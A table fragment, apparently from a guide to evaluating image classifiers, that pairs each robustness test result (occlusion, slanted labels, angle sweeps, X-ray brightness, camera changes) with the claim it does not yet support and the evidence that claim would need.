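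| Accuracy fell by less than two points with a grey square over 20% of the picture. | The app recognises products behind a hand. | Photos with real hands, or cut-outs of hands pasted onto test pictures |
| A warp that imitates a 30° slant of a flat label lowered accuracy by six points. | The app loses six points when users photograph the package from 30° to one side. | Photos of real packages from that angle |
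| The classifier labelled 45% of the pictures correctly at every tested angle, in steps of 2°. | No angle in that range can change the label of those pictures. | Certification of each picture over the whole range |
| The AUROC of the X-ray system stayed the same when the images became brighter. | The system detects as many sick patients as before. | True-positive and false-positive rates at the threshold in use, for each disease and patient group |
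| Pictures with low scores on damaged copies failed more often in mild recaptures with this camera. | The same scores will find the failures with any camera or in very poor light. | Recaptures with the other camera and lighting |
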